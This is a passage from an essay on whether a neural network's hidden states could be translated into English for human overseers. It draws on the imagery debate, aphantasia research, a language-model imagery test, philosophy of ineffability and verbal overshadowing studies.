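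Kosslyn and colleagues also insisted that knowledge of the brain was crucial. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, is laid out like a distorted map of the visual field, so that neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring patches of tissue. If people use this map when they imagine a shape, then something in the brain depicts the shape fairly literally. In 1999 Kosslyn's group found that this area was active while people compared imagined patterns of stripes. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses slowed people at the task, whether the stripes were imagined or visible. In a 2015 study, Naselaris and colleagues used a model of how early visual areas respond to visual features to identify, from activity in those areas, which of many paintings a person was imagining.

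Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, declared the debate over. They argued that people do not always rely on propositions, because they can also use at least one other format, a depictive one. In *Mental Imagery*, another review from that year, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) described a visual image as a depictive representation that works like a weak form of perception. The claim that people have both formats is more modest than the claim that all imagery is pictorial.

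Other evidence fits the depictive view less well. Some patients with damage to the early visual areas still report vivid images. Spagna and colleagues pooled 27 brain-imaging studies in 2021 and found consistent activity in a region further forward, in the left temporal lobe, but no sign that imagery involved the early visual areas. Pylyshyn had argued in 2002 that even if every finding of activity in the visual cortex held up, it would not show that images are depictive, because that conclusion doesn't fit how people use images in thought.

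It is also unclear what the activity means. Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026), in *Spiking the Mind*, point out that brain scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, not the electrical spikes by which neurons communicate. When a person sees something, signals from the eye make neurons in the visual cortex fire, whereas in imagining, the signals come from higher areas through connections that mostly adjust existing firing, often by suppressing it. Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that imagery reshapes the spontaneous activity of the early visual areas without making them fire much more, which would help explain why mental images are fainter than what we see. Nobody has yet recorded spikes from these areas in a person who was imagining something. If they are right, it is wrong to describe imagery as "perception in reverse". The format of imagery would still be an open question, because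 activity reshaped by suppression could still follow the map of the visual field.

### Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot settle it

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavioural experiments could never show whether mental images are pictures or propositions. His argument applies to any theory in which people form an image of a stimulus, transform it and use the result to answer.

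1. Let E be the process that turns a stimulus s into an image, T the transformation and R the process that produces an answer. The image theory predicts the answer R T E(s), reading from right to left.
2. Suppose that a code f assigns a different set of propositions to every image. The code then has an inverse, f⁻¹, which leads from the propositions back to the image.
3. Build a propositional theory from the processes E′ = f E, T′ = f T f⁻¹ and R′ = R f⁻¹.
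4. This theory predicts the answer R′ T′ E′(s) = R f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(s). Each f⁻¹ f cancels, which leaves R T E(s), as before.
5. If the new processes also take as long as the old ones for every stimulus, the two theories predict the same response times.

The same method turns a propositional theory into an image theory. Anderson concluded that behavioural data can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, because a change in the processes can always compensate for a change in the representation. Without decisive physiological evidence, nobody could establish whether an image was pictorial or propositional.

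For the L, an image theorist might propose a grid with four filled cells, which the mind turns as a whole. To match this, f lists the filled cells, and the new transformation T′ fills in a grid from the list, turns the grid and writes out a new list. This always gives the right answer, but it is hardly a rival to the image theory, because all the turning takes place in a grid.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both published replies in 1979 that raised this kind of difficulty. Hayes-Roth questioned whether such imitations count as serious alternatives. Translating into the other format and back takes work, and a theory that includes this work will not automatically predict the same times. Pylyshyn thought Anderson had set the standard for a theory too low. Giving the right answers after the right delays is not enough if the theorist has to choose the delays to fit each experiment. The mind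 presumably has a fixed set of basic operations, and a theory should derive the times from them.

Neither reply refutes the logic of Anderson's proof, but the proof has less practical force than it first seems to. Step 5 is a stipulation. In practice, one theory may predict a straight line while the other can only accommodate it, and most scientists would count that in favour of the first.

Step 2 matters more for translation. It in effect assumes that images and propositions are informationally equivalent, so anyone who accepts it has already granted that some set of propositions captures everything in an image. This is close to the second premise. Anderson did not have to show that the propositions were in English, and the proof gives no reason to think they would be.

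### People who cannot form images

Between 1% and 4% of people report no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. If rotation tasks required a mental picture, these people should fail them.

The first well-studied case was MX, a retired man who suddenly lost the ability to picture things after a heart procedure. Adam Zeman and colleagues described him in *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010). MX rated himself as having almost no imagery, but he performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. When he tried to picture famous faces, areas at the back of his brain were less active, and areas at the front more active, than in other people.

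*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that MX's response times on Shepard and Metzler's task set him apart from ten men of similar age and occupation. Their times rose with the angle, as usual, apart from a drop at 180°. MX's times rose between 0° and 40° and then stayed almost flat until 160°. He took longer overall but was just as accurate. MX said that he compared the angles between the parts of the objects. This would explain why his times stayed almost flat, because those angles are the same however far a rigid object turns. His method resembles the shortcut for the L, which compared signs without rotating anything.

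Larger samples do not support treating a straight-line rise in response time with angle as the mark of a mental picture, or its absence as a sign of another method. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, tested a large group of people with aphantasia on the block shapes and on a task with a human figure. They were slower but more accurate than controls on both tasks, and response times rose in a straight line with angle in both groups. The people with aphantasia mostly described analytic strategies based on logical criteria, while the controls mostly described turning the object. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* finds the same broad pattern across studies, with people with aphantasia at least as accurate as controls and often slower.

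People who report no pictures at all can therefore show the straight-line relation between angle and response time that began the debate. This supports Pylyshyn's warning against inferring the format of thought from response times, but it does not show that people with aphantasia think in propositions. Phillips argues in *Aphantasia reimagined* that many of them lack only object imagery, which presents colours and surfaces, and keep spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. A rotation task needs only the arrangement. MX may be an example. When Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues gave him tilted letters in *Spatial transformation in mental rotation tasks in aphantasia*, they found signs of spatial transformation that varied with the angle as they did in controls, though not when the letters were mirror-reversed.

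Another possibility is that people with aphantasia have images but are not conscious of them. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they looked at striped patterns or tried to imagine them. The study included 14 people with aphantasia and 18 controls, according to Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*. A program could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern a person was trying to imagine, equally well in both groups. In the controls, imagining a pattern produced activity similar to seeing it, so a program could use one to identify the other. This failed in people with aphantasia. Their activity also appeared in the opposite hemisphere from usual, the left rather than the right for the left half of the visual field.

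Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, compared this to a brain that does the maths without showing the result on a screen. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex*, replied that activity so unlike perception should not count as unconscious imagery. *The diversity of consciousness* (2026) likewise includes among its criteria a resemblance to the pattern for seeing the same thing. Decoding may also depend on the task. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, blindfolded participants listened to evocative sounds. For people with aphantasia, a decoder could identify the sound from activity in the primary visual cortex when they only listened, but not when they tried to imagine what they heard.

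A decoder that picks the right pattern from a short list shows that the activity carries information about the pattern. It does not show what format the information is in, or that the person could report it. The same distinction applies to reading a hidden state.

### Language models on an imagery test

Language models allow a different kind of test because they take in and produce text. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave several models a task that Finke, Pinker and Farah had devised in 1989. In one item, the reader imagines a capital D, turns it 90° to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention an umbrella, and psychologists had generally thought that people could find the answer only by inspecting a mental image.

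McCarty and Morales used 12 items from the original study and wrote 48 new ones, so that the models could not have learned all the answers in training. They recruited 100 people, who each heard 15 items and were not allowed to draw. Other volunteers then looked at a picture of each finished figure and rated how well every answer described it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These volunteers gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd", so the researchers averaged the volunteers' ratings with their own.

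| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, with images generated at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales report that the top four models did significantly better than people. This is doubtful for o3, because its p-value was 0.0067 and they had tightened their threshold for significance to 0.0028 to account for making 18 comparisons. The other three models' p-values were well below the threshold.

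Writing out the reasoning seems to have been essential. GPT-5's score rose steadily from 2.04 to 3.35 as its reasoning setting went from minimal to high. o3 scored worse when it had to generate a picture at each step and consult it, perhaps because image generators are bad at combining parts correctly. Human participants who reported more vivid imagery did no better than the others, and the only one with the lowest possible imagery score came fifth out of the hundred.

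McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be enough for such tasks, and consider three explanations. A model might reason purely in propositions that it learned from text. It might reason in propositions but also draw on what it learned from pictures in training. Or it might form something like images internally. They think the third is unlikely because models are so poor at composing pictures. Their evidence does not clearly separate the first two. The models that beat people also accept images as input, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they were built. Qwen 3, which was trained on text without images, came last. Qwen 3 VL, which was also trained on images, scored somewhat higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

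The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden states, because the layers that compute each written token could represent the turned D in any format. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the models could write out as many intermediate steps as their settings allowed, while the human participants had to hold everything in their heads. Still, the results count against the objector on LessWrong, because they show that a system can state several transformations of a shape in words, work through them with the help of written steps and recognise the result, at least when the shapes are a few letters.

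### What either side's victory would mean for translation

Even if Pylyshyn was right that all imagery is propositional, the propositions would not be English sentences. The psychologist Allan Paivio, as quoted in *Conceivability and possibility*, described them as "completely amodal abstract conceptual structures", meaning that they are not tied to any one of the senses. *Imagery in the entropic associative memory* describes the propositional side as positing a language of thought, with abstract symbols and its own grammar. Establishing the second premise would still require showing that every symbol in this language has an English equivalent, and the rotation experiments provide no evidence about that.

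Pylyshyn's own explanation of scanning shows the gap, because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. He compares it to grammar, where speakers notice at once when a sentence breaks a rule they could not state. Linguists have stated many such rules after a great deal of work, so tacit knowledge may be expressible even if the person who has it cannot state it. Similarly, a neural network whose hidden states were propositional could be unable to put them into words, and an overseer would still depend on the third premise, that someone can find the words.

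Even if Kosslyn was right that some imagery is depictive, it could still be described, at least crudely. By his definition, a depictive representation specifies points and their values, and a list of statements can specify them too. For a grid of 100 by 100 points, each black or white, 10,000 statements of the form "the point in row 3, column 7 is black" would make a complete, though tedious, description.

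A better description would name the shape and add the details that a picture has to include. A depictive representation of an L must have a specific size and orientation, which the words "an L" leave open. English can specify both with a phrase such as "two units tall and tilted 30° to the left". A complete description of a depictive representation is therefore possible, but it is longer, sometimes much longer.

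The same goes for several shapes turning at once. If three L's start upright and turn anticlockwise at 60°, 40° and 20° per second, then after one second they are tilted by those same angles, and this sentence has described all three. A reader who wants to know whether the first now overlaps the second still has to work it out from the description, which takes time and effort. The objector's example shows that words can be slow, but it does not show that they must leave something out.

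## Whether some contents cannot be said

The second premise of the argument for translatability is that natural language can express any content a hidden state has. Some philosophers have defended nearly as broad a claim about human thought. Others have looked for contents that no sentence can express, mostly in colours, tastes and music.

### Effability and expressibility

In the 1970s the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz proposed the principle of effability, which holds that for any proposition, every natural language has a sentence that expresses it. This implies that anything one language can say, every other can say too. The principle allows the sentence to be longer in some languages than in others, and it allows new words. If a language has no word for a photon, its speakers can coin one and define it in words they already have.

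In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle defended a similar principle of expressibility, "whatever can be meant can be said". He admitted that an existing language may not be adequate to what a speaker means, but held that the speaker can in principle enrich it with new terms or other devices. Both principles therefore concern what a language could express after improvements, which makes them hard to refute and less helpful to an overseer who has to read a text today.

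Words can also express something without having the effect the speaker wants. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of someone who says "I can't tell you how happy I am". The speaker can easily say how happy they are ("very, very happy"), but the words will not make the listener feel it. Someone overseeing a neural network needs to know what a hidden state represents, but does not need to feel anything.

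*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) notes that nobody can prove effability, that one counterexample would refute it, and that every attempt to find one has failed. These failures are weaker evidence for effability than they seem. Hofweber points out in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (2005) that no one can say in English that the property of being F is inexpressible in English, because the sentence would express that property. We would therefore expect to have no counterexample for English stated in English, whether or not effability is true.

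The opposite extreme is the thesis that no sentence fully encodes a proposition, even when we know who "I" refers to and which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. *You can say what you think* argues that thoughts can still generally be put into words, and starts by denying that thoughts have to be propositions.

That denial also exposes a gap in Katz's principle, which covers only propositions. If a hidden state has a depictive format, the principle applies to it only once someone has shown that a set of propositions captures the same content, as the 10,000 statements capture the content of the black-and-white grid.

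### Properties that a language lacks

Hofweber's 2005 paper argues indirectly that some properties are inexpressible in English, meaning that no English predicate, however complex, expresses them. Ancient Greek had no way to express the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. We have no reason to think that no language could express more than English does, so future languages will probably express properties that English cannot, just as English expresses properties that Ancient Greek could not.

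The example is less clear than it looks, because "expressible" has several senses. Ancient Greek had no predicate that meant "tasting better than Diet Pepsi" in every context. But an ancient Greek with a glass of Diet Pepsi in front of him could have expressed that property by saying "tasting better than this". Hofweber calls such a property "loosely speaker expressible", meaning that a speaker of the language could express it in some possible situation. It was not "factually" expressible, because no ancient Greek ever had a Diet Pepsi to refer to.

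In the 2016 paper, Hofweber asks about facts that people could not think or state even with unlimited time and memory. One argument is that a honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece is in an economic crisis, and some being might be as far above us as we are above honeybees. That being could list facts that are beyond us, and those facts would be there even if the being did not exist. Hofweber also argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the facts were exactly those that human minds can represent.

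Another argument compares the number of sentences with the number of facts. English sentences are finite strings built from a finite vocabulary, so one could put them all in a numbered list. No such list can contain all the real numbers, and for each real number there is a separate fact, that it is a real number. There are therefore more facts than sentences. The word "this" lets one sentence state different facts on different occasions, but it is of little use for picking out real numbers.

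Hofweber finds good, though not conclusive, reason to reject an assumption that these arguments share. If that assumption is false, there are no ineffable facts.

### More shades than concepts

The best-known argument that experience contains more detail than thought can capture comes from Gareth Evans, who asked in 1982 whether we really have "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" that we can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* illustrates it with two similar reds, red27 and red29. The argument runs as follows.

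1. A person can see that red27 and red29 differ.
2. The person's experience of red27 therefore represents that particular shade, and not just red.
3. If the content of an experience is conceptual, the person must have a concept for everything it represents.
4. The person has only the concept "red", which covers both shades.
5. So the content of the experience is not conceptual.

This conclusion is about concepts. Extending it to language requires the further premise that nobody can express a content for which the person having the experience lacks a concept. The example casts doubt on that premise, since anyone with the colour chart can use "red27" to name the shade.

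Some theories of vision say that the early visual system represents "zero-crossings", points where a measure of changing brightness passes through zero, which help to locate edges. Few people who see edges have this concept, but the theorists do, and they can state what the visual system represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection to Evans's argument, that it may show only that a person can be in a state without having the concepts that describe its content, not that the content is of a special kind. Similarly, a network could represent something that its overseers have a word for but it does not.

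Someone can also have a concept without having a word for it. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, imagines a feral child who has no language but reliably identifies fish and knows which ones taste good and which swim in shallow water. This child has the concept of a fish. For Connolly, having a concept means being able to classify things as belonging to a type, so even a machine that classifies square things as square has the concept of a square. Connolly argues that our senses classify every shade before we become conscious of it, and that we therefore have a concept for each one. If that is right, Evans's fourth premise is false, but having a concept for red27 still doesn't give anyone a word for it.

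### "That shade"

John McDowell replied to Evans that we have concepts fine enough for any shade, because we can look at it and think "that shade". After objections from Christopher Peacocke, McDowell changed the phrase to "coloured thus" (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015, *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*).

Such a phrase works only while a sample is in view. A reader who finds "the wall was that shade" in a letter learns almost nothing about the wall's colour. McDowell accepted that a person with a real concept must be able to use it again in thought, at least briefly, after the sample is gone. Abath (2005) explains in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities* that the reply works only if we can recognise everything we perceive.

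People can't remember shades as finely as they see them. They can see the difference between red27 and red29 side by side, but if one chip is replaced by another a moment later, they may be unable to say whether the shade is the same. Philippe Chuard and others have answered that a person can have the concept "that shade" without being able to recognise the shade later. This may save McDowell's theory of perception, but it doesn't help with writing, because a reader has to identify the shade later.

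Richard Heck objected that pointing needs a target. In an illusion, a person might experience a shade that nothing in the world has, and "that shade" would refer to nothing. Heck also argued that we can point to a shade only because we already experience it, so pointing can't give the experience its content. Settegast (2023) defends McDowell in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, but says most philosophers now seem to think McDowell lost this part of the debate.

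Diana Raffman made a similar case about music in her 1993 book *Language, Music, and Mind*. Listeners sort notes into a few categories, such as the twelve steps of the Western scale. Performers vary pitch and timing within these categories, and listeners hear the variations but can't remember them as types they could recognise and name. Raffman called this nuance ineffability. For example, violinists may tune their A to 440 or 443 vibrations per second, and both count as A because the next step up is at about 466. Many listeners would hear the difference if one note directly followed the other, but few could say the next day which one they had heard.

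An electronic tuner could identify a pitch that a listener has no word for. "443 vibrations per second" specifies the pitch exactly, although it doesn't convey how the note sounds. The listener's memory loses the exact pitch before language is involved.

### Ineffability as lost information

In Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, this kind of loss becomes a quantity that one can calculate. They were interested in why conscious experience seems richer than anything we can say about it, but their measure applies to any process that turns one thing into another. Let X be the inner state and Y the report. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, needed to specify the state. The ineffability of X is what remains uncertain after the report,

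H(X | Y) = H(X) − I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that state and report share. Suppose that a person sees one of eight equally likely shades of red. It takes 3 bits to specify the shade. If the person says only "light red" or "dark red", with four shades in each group, the report provides 1 bit and leaves an ineffability of 2. With eight separate names it would be 0.

Ji and colleagues propose that much of the loss comes before speech. They model working memory as a system that moves through a series of states and settles near an attractor, a pattern of activity that stays stable for a while. This is why people see the Necker cube in one orientation or the other, and never as a mixture. Let X now stand for the whole path and A for the attractor where it ends. The path determines the attractor, but several paths lead to the same one, so H(X | A) is greater than 0. Therefore

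H(X) = H(X, A) = H(A) + H(X | A) > H(A)

and the attractor always contains less information than the path. On this model, only attractors last long enough for the parts of the brain that produce speech to use them. If the eight shades settle into two attractors, 2 bits are gone before the person looks for a word, and no vocabulary can bring them back.

Putting the attractor into words can then lose more information. If S is the experience, A the attractor and M the message, then H(S | M) ≥ H(S | A), because M depends on S only through A and further processing can't restore lost information. For instance, "I saw a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour and pose, even if the speaker remembers them.

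Ji and colleagues point out a flaw in their own measure. If Bob thinks about Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, Alice's thought has low ineffability given Bob's, since one predicts the other. So they also use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), the length of the shortest computer program that produces x when given y. This is high for Alice's thought given Bob's, because a program that produces a thought about tennis from one about Beethoven has to contain a good deal of information about tennis.

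This second measure implies that every experience s can in principle be described, even to a listener who knows nothing, because K(s | m) is at most about K(s) for any message m, and K(s) is finite. The argument assumes that states consist of discrete values, such as the finite-precision numbers in a computer. This is a simplification for a brain but true of a hidden state. However, the argument guarantees only a program that prints the numbers, which is again transcription, so the second premise remains unproved.

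Ji and colleagues' result about listeners has more bearing on who could read a translation. They show that the average ineffability of Alice's experience to Bob is at most

H(S | m) + K(p_A | p_B) + c

where p_A and p_B describe how each of their brains produces its states, and c is a constant. K(p_A | p_B) is small when the two are alike. If Alice describes red to a Bob who has been blind from birth, it may be very large. This is only a ceiling, so a large difference between two minds permits a large loss without forcing one. A human reader and a neural network are presumably less alike than two people, and the formula therefore gives the reader little assurance.

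### Four failures and a digital state

People call a content unsayable when any of four different things has gone wrong.

A language may have no word for something yet, as Ancient Greek had none for Diet Pepsi. This is probably common with the contents of hidden states, since a network trained to predict text can learn any regularity that improves its predictions, whether or not anyone has named it. The obvious remedy is to coin new words.

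Some contents may take too long to describe. Hofweber gives the example of the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. About 10²⁴ grains make some 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and a person could state any one of them but would not live long enough to state them all. Human vision raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts the flow through the optic nerve at tens of megabits per second and the limit of conscious report at a few hundred bits per second. At 10 megabits and 300 bits per second, reporting one second of sight would take over nine hours. A hidden state contains far less information than either example, but a network produces one at every layer and every token, so length is a serious problem for the third premise.

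Sometimes a speaker can express a content only by pointing. A digital state can always be identified without pointing, because every possible value has an exact numeral. On a computer screen, even a shade as specific as red27 is three whole numbers between 0 and 255. An observer can also restate contents that depend on a point of view. "I am hungry now" may express something that only one person can think at one moment, but "Hofweber is hungry at noon" gives an observer the same information. If a hidden state represents "the word being read now", an overseer can write "the 57th word of the prompt". Pointing may still be the only practical way to show a reader what a state represents, for instance when it tracks the look of a painter's brushwork.

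Finally, a content may be unsayable in principle. Hofweber's test is to imagine a being that can think the content and has mastered our language, but still couldn't communicate it to us, whatever help it gave. The counting argument, that there are too few sentences to express every content, fails for hidden states. At finite precision, a hidden state has an enormous but finite number of possible values, while English has infinitely many sentences. But having enough sentences does not show that any of them means what a given state means.

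The honeybee argument still holds, because it concerns what minds can grasp, not how many states they have. But it is weaker for networks than for gods. A honeybee can't describe a human brain, whereas people can write down every number and operation in a network and could in principle do the whole computation on paper. If a state's content consists in the information it carries and how the network uses it, as in the theories Chalmers considers, then people can state everything that fixes the content, however long it takes. They might still lack the concept. They could know exactly when a state occurs and what it does, yet be unable to think what the network thinks with it, if it thinks anything.

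### When a new word helps

Katz and Searle both rely on new words to fill gaps in a language. A new word defined in familiar terms makes sentences shorter but doesn't let us express anything new. A word for something that no familiar terms describe could, but the reader must have some other way to learn what it refers to.

Hofweber imagines aliens who give us one of their predicates, "is wallereanesfsa". We could then say that something is wallereanesfsa, and our sentence might even represent the fact the aliens have in mind, but we would not understand it. An overseer could translate any hidden state in this way by inventing a name for it, but would learn nothing about the state by doing so.

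Whether a description of a colour works depends on what the reader has already seen. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) observes that people who know cobalt blue and royal blue can easily imagine a shade between them, but argues that no description can convey an experience unlike any the reader has had. It may even be impossible to check whether someone has learned a word for a private experience. Two people can both use the label "awe", but *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) notes that we currently have no way to establish whether their experiences are the same.

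Hidden states are easier in this respect, because everyone can inspect the same numbers and a researcher can reproduce the same state. In the earlier example of the eight-number state, an overseer could coin the word "zorp" for any state whose last two numbers are 1 and −1. A reader given this definition could identify every zorp without knowing that it has to do with shapes. If the overseer added that a zorp represents a figure whose short arm points up, the reader would understand, but could have understood that explanation without the new word.

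If nobody knows a familiar description of a zorp, the overseer can show the reader many figures that produce one and many that don't. We can then test the reader by asking which new figures will produce a zorp, and what the network will do if someone changes those two numbers. A reader who keeps answering correctly has learned what "zorp" refers to, at least over the range of figures tested. If the reader does no better than chance, a translation containing the word is no more useful to them than the original numbers.

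## What happens when thinking is put into words

People who describe a face they have seen are sometimes worse at recognising it afterwards, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Translating a network's latent reasoning into text might similarly spoil what the network represents in its hidden states. That depends on why describing a face can impair recognition, which psychologists have disagreed about for more than thirty years.

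### Describing a bank robber

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half of the viewers then described the robber's face in writing, in as much detail as they could, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a lineup of eight photographs. Of the people who had listed capitals, 63.6% chose the right man, compared with only 38.6% of those who had described his face.

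This was a surprise, because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it. It also raised a practical worry, since police routinely ask witnesses for a description before showing them a lineup. Other researchers later reported similar effects for voices, music and abstract figures, but some could not reproduce the effect for faces, as Chin and Schooler note in *Why do words hurt?* (2008).

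Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, pooled 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.12. The true effect may be even smaller. Gregory Francis argued in 2012 that the published studies contained more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished.

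Schooler had noticed the effect shrinking over the years and had written about such "decline effects". When a journal proposed a large replication, Schooler (2014) saw a "win–win situation", because any outcome would support one of the two effects he had endorsed.

*Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) presents results from 31 laboratories. The organisers meant to copy the 1990 experiment but got the order of the tasks wrong. Participants described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes, then saw the lineup. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 laboratories ran the experiment again in the original order.

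People who described the robber immediately were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who listed countries and capitals (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7 points). This effect was distinguishable from zero only in the pooled data, not in any single laboratory's results. In the original order, people who waited 20 minutes, described him and went straight to the lineup were 16 points less likely to pick him (interval 12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction.

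These results provide little evidence that the effect has declined. When the description was delayed, the effect was roughly the same size as in 1990. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had also tried an early description and found a drop of 22 points, but they tested only 75 people. The confidence interval ran from under 1 point to 44, so their estimate may have been too high.

### Why the timing mattered

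Swapping the tasks changes two intervals at once. In the original order, people wait longer between seeing the robber and describing him, and have no break between describing him and choosing from the lineup. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which interval mattered. If the effect requires a lineup straight after the description, it should rarely be a problem for the police. But if it depends on a delay before the description, it could affect most witnesses, because they rarely describe a criminal right after the crime.

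In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues randomly assigned 4,501 American adults to describe the robber, or list capitals, after 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Describing him had no detectable effect on accuracy after 5 or 10 minutes, but lowered it by about 7 percentage points after 15 minutes and 6 after 20. In a further experiment with 3,174 people, the effect appeared between 12 and 14 minutes. The researchers suggest that a memory enters a critical period at about that time, when words can suddenly interfere with it.

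Their design allows another reading. To keep the time from video to lineup at 25 minutes, they made people who described the robber earlier wait longer afterwards (15, 10, 5 or 0 minutes). The effect may therefore have appeared because the lineup came soon after the description. The title of a paper by Marmurek and colleagues (2022) supports this reading, stating that overshadowing at an immediate test "is independent of video-task delay". Meissner and Brigham had also found that the effect was more likely when the lineup immediately followed the description.

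### A worse memory or a more cautious witness

The lineups in all these experiments included the robber, so anyone who answered "not present" was wrong. This makes the results ambiguous. Suppose that a witness picks the most familiar face only if its familiarity passes some threshold, called a response criterion. A witness who raises this threshold will pick the robber less often even if their memory is as good as before. To find out whether memory has suffered, researchers also need to know how often witnesses pick an innocent person.

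In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) therefore gave about half of their participants a lineup without the robber. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) did the same with 2,000 people and a new video of a man stealing a handbag from a car. The table compares the experiments in which people described the criminal after a delay of 20 minutes. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the estimated chance that a witness would pick a particular innocent suspect.

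| Experiment | Correct, no description | Correct, description | False, no description | False, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 original | 64 | 39 | unknown | unknown |
| 22 laboratories | 54 | 38 | unknown | unknown |
| Wilson and colleagues | 62 | 38 | 9 | 7 |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 18–30 | 60 | 44 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 60 and over | 37 | 20 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

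Describing a face does make people more cautious, since false picks fell along with correct ones wherever researchers measured them. But in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, describing the robber also made people's picks less reliable. Caution alone would not explain this, because a stricter criterion should mostly remove doubtful picks and leave the more reliable ones. People who gave no description picked the robber about seven times as often as any given innocent man, while those who gave one picked him only about five times as often. A fuller analysis using people's confidence ratings confirmed that those who gave a description were worse at telling guilty from innocent. Wilson and colleagues found no such loss when people described the robber straight after the video.

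Holdstock and colleagues used the delayed order and found no significant loss either. Among the younger adults, the ratio of correct to false picks rose from about 11 to 14, as a stricter criterion alone would predict. Among the older adults, it stayed near 6. Reviewers had approved the hypotheses and analysis before data collection, which makes the result more credible. The experiment may still have missed a small loss, because the estimated ability to tell guilty from innocent suspects was slightly lower after a description in both age groups.

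In Protzko and colleagues' data, after 20 minutes, describing the robber raised the share of "not present" answers from 23% to 39%, but accuracy among people who picked somebody was 39% with or without a description. After 15 minutes, a description lowered that accuracy from 39% to 32%. The drop in correct picks is well established, but these mixed results leave open how much of it reflects damage to memory.

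### What the description might do

One explanation is that people recode the face into words and then rely on the words. Remembering the written description "young, white, brown hair" will not help a witness much in choosing among eight young white men with brown hair. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* simulates this process in a computer model. According to Holdstock and colleagues, the model could no longer distinguish old faces from new ones when the description fitted both.

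Wilson and colleagues found support for this account by counting words. Descriptions written after 20 minutes contained fewer words that set the robber apart from the other men than immediate descriptions did, but about as many words that fitted all of them. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found overshadowing in both children and adults. They found no link between the accuracy of people's descriptions and their success at the lineup, although this account would lead one to expect that people who write poor descriptions choose badly.

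Another explanation is that describing a face changes how people look at faces. We usually recognise a face as a whole, but to describe one we have to go through the nose, the chin and the eyebrows one by one. A witness who is still in this frame of mind at the lineup will compare noses and chins there too. This would explain why describing a different face can also impair recognition, as Dodson, Johnson and Schooler reported in 1997, and why a break before the lineup helps, since the habit has time to wear off.

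Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that trying to describe a face may show people how little they remember, so that they adopt a stricter criterion for accusing anyone. This fits the rise in "not present" answers well, but it does not explain why people in Wilson and colleagues' delayed experiments became worse at telling the robber from the others.

The visual memory seems to survive the description. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, discusses an experiment from the 1990 paper in which describing a face did less harm when people had little time to choose from the lineup, as though the visual memory came to mind first and the verbal one interfered only later. Brandimonte and colleagues also reduced the interference by giving people visual cues. Neither method should have worked if describing a face had erased the visual memory.

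People with aphantasia provide another test. In *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* (2024), describing a stimulus impaired recognition in 70 controls but not in 61 people with aphantasia. Those with aphantasia may have had no visual representation for the words to interfere with, or describing may not have changed how they processed what they saw. But the study could not separate changes in memory from changes in how readily participants said they recognized something. Describing may also have had less room to impair recognition in people with aphantasia, because their memory was worse than the controls' even when they described nothing.

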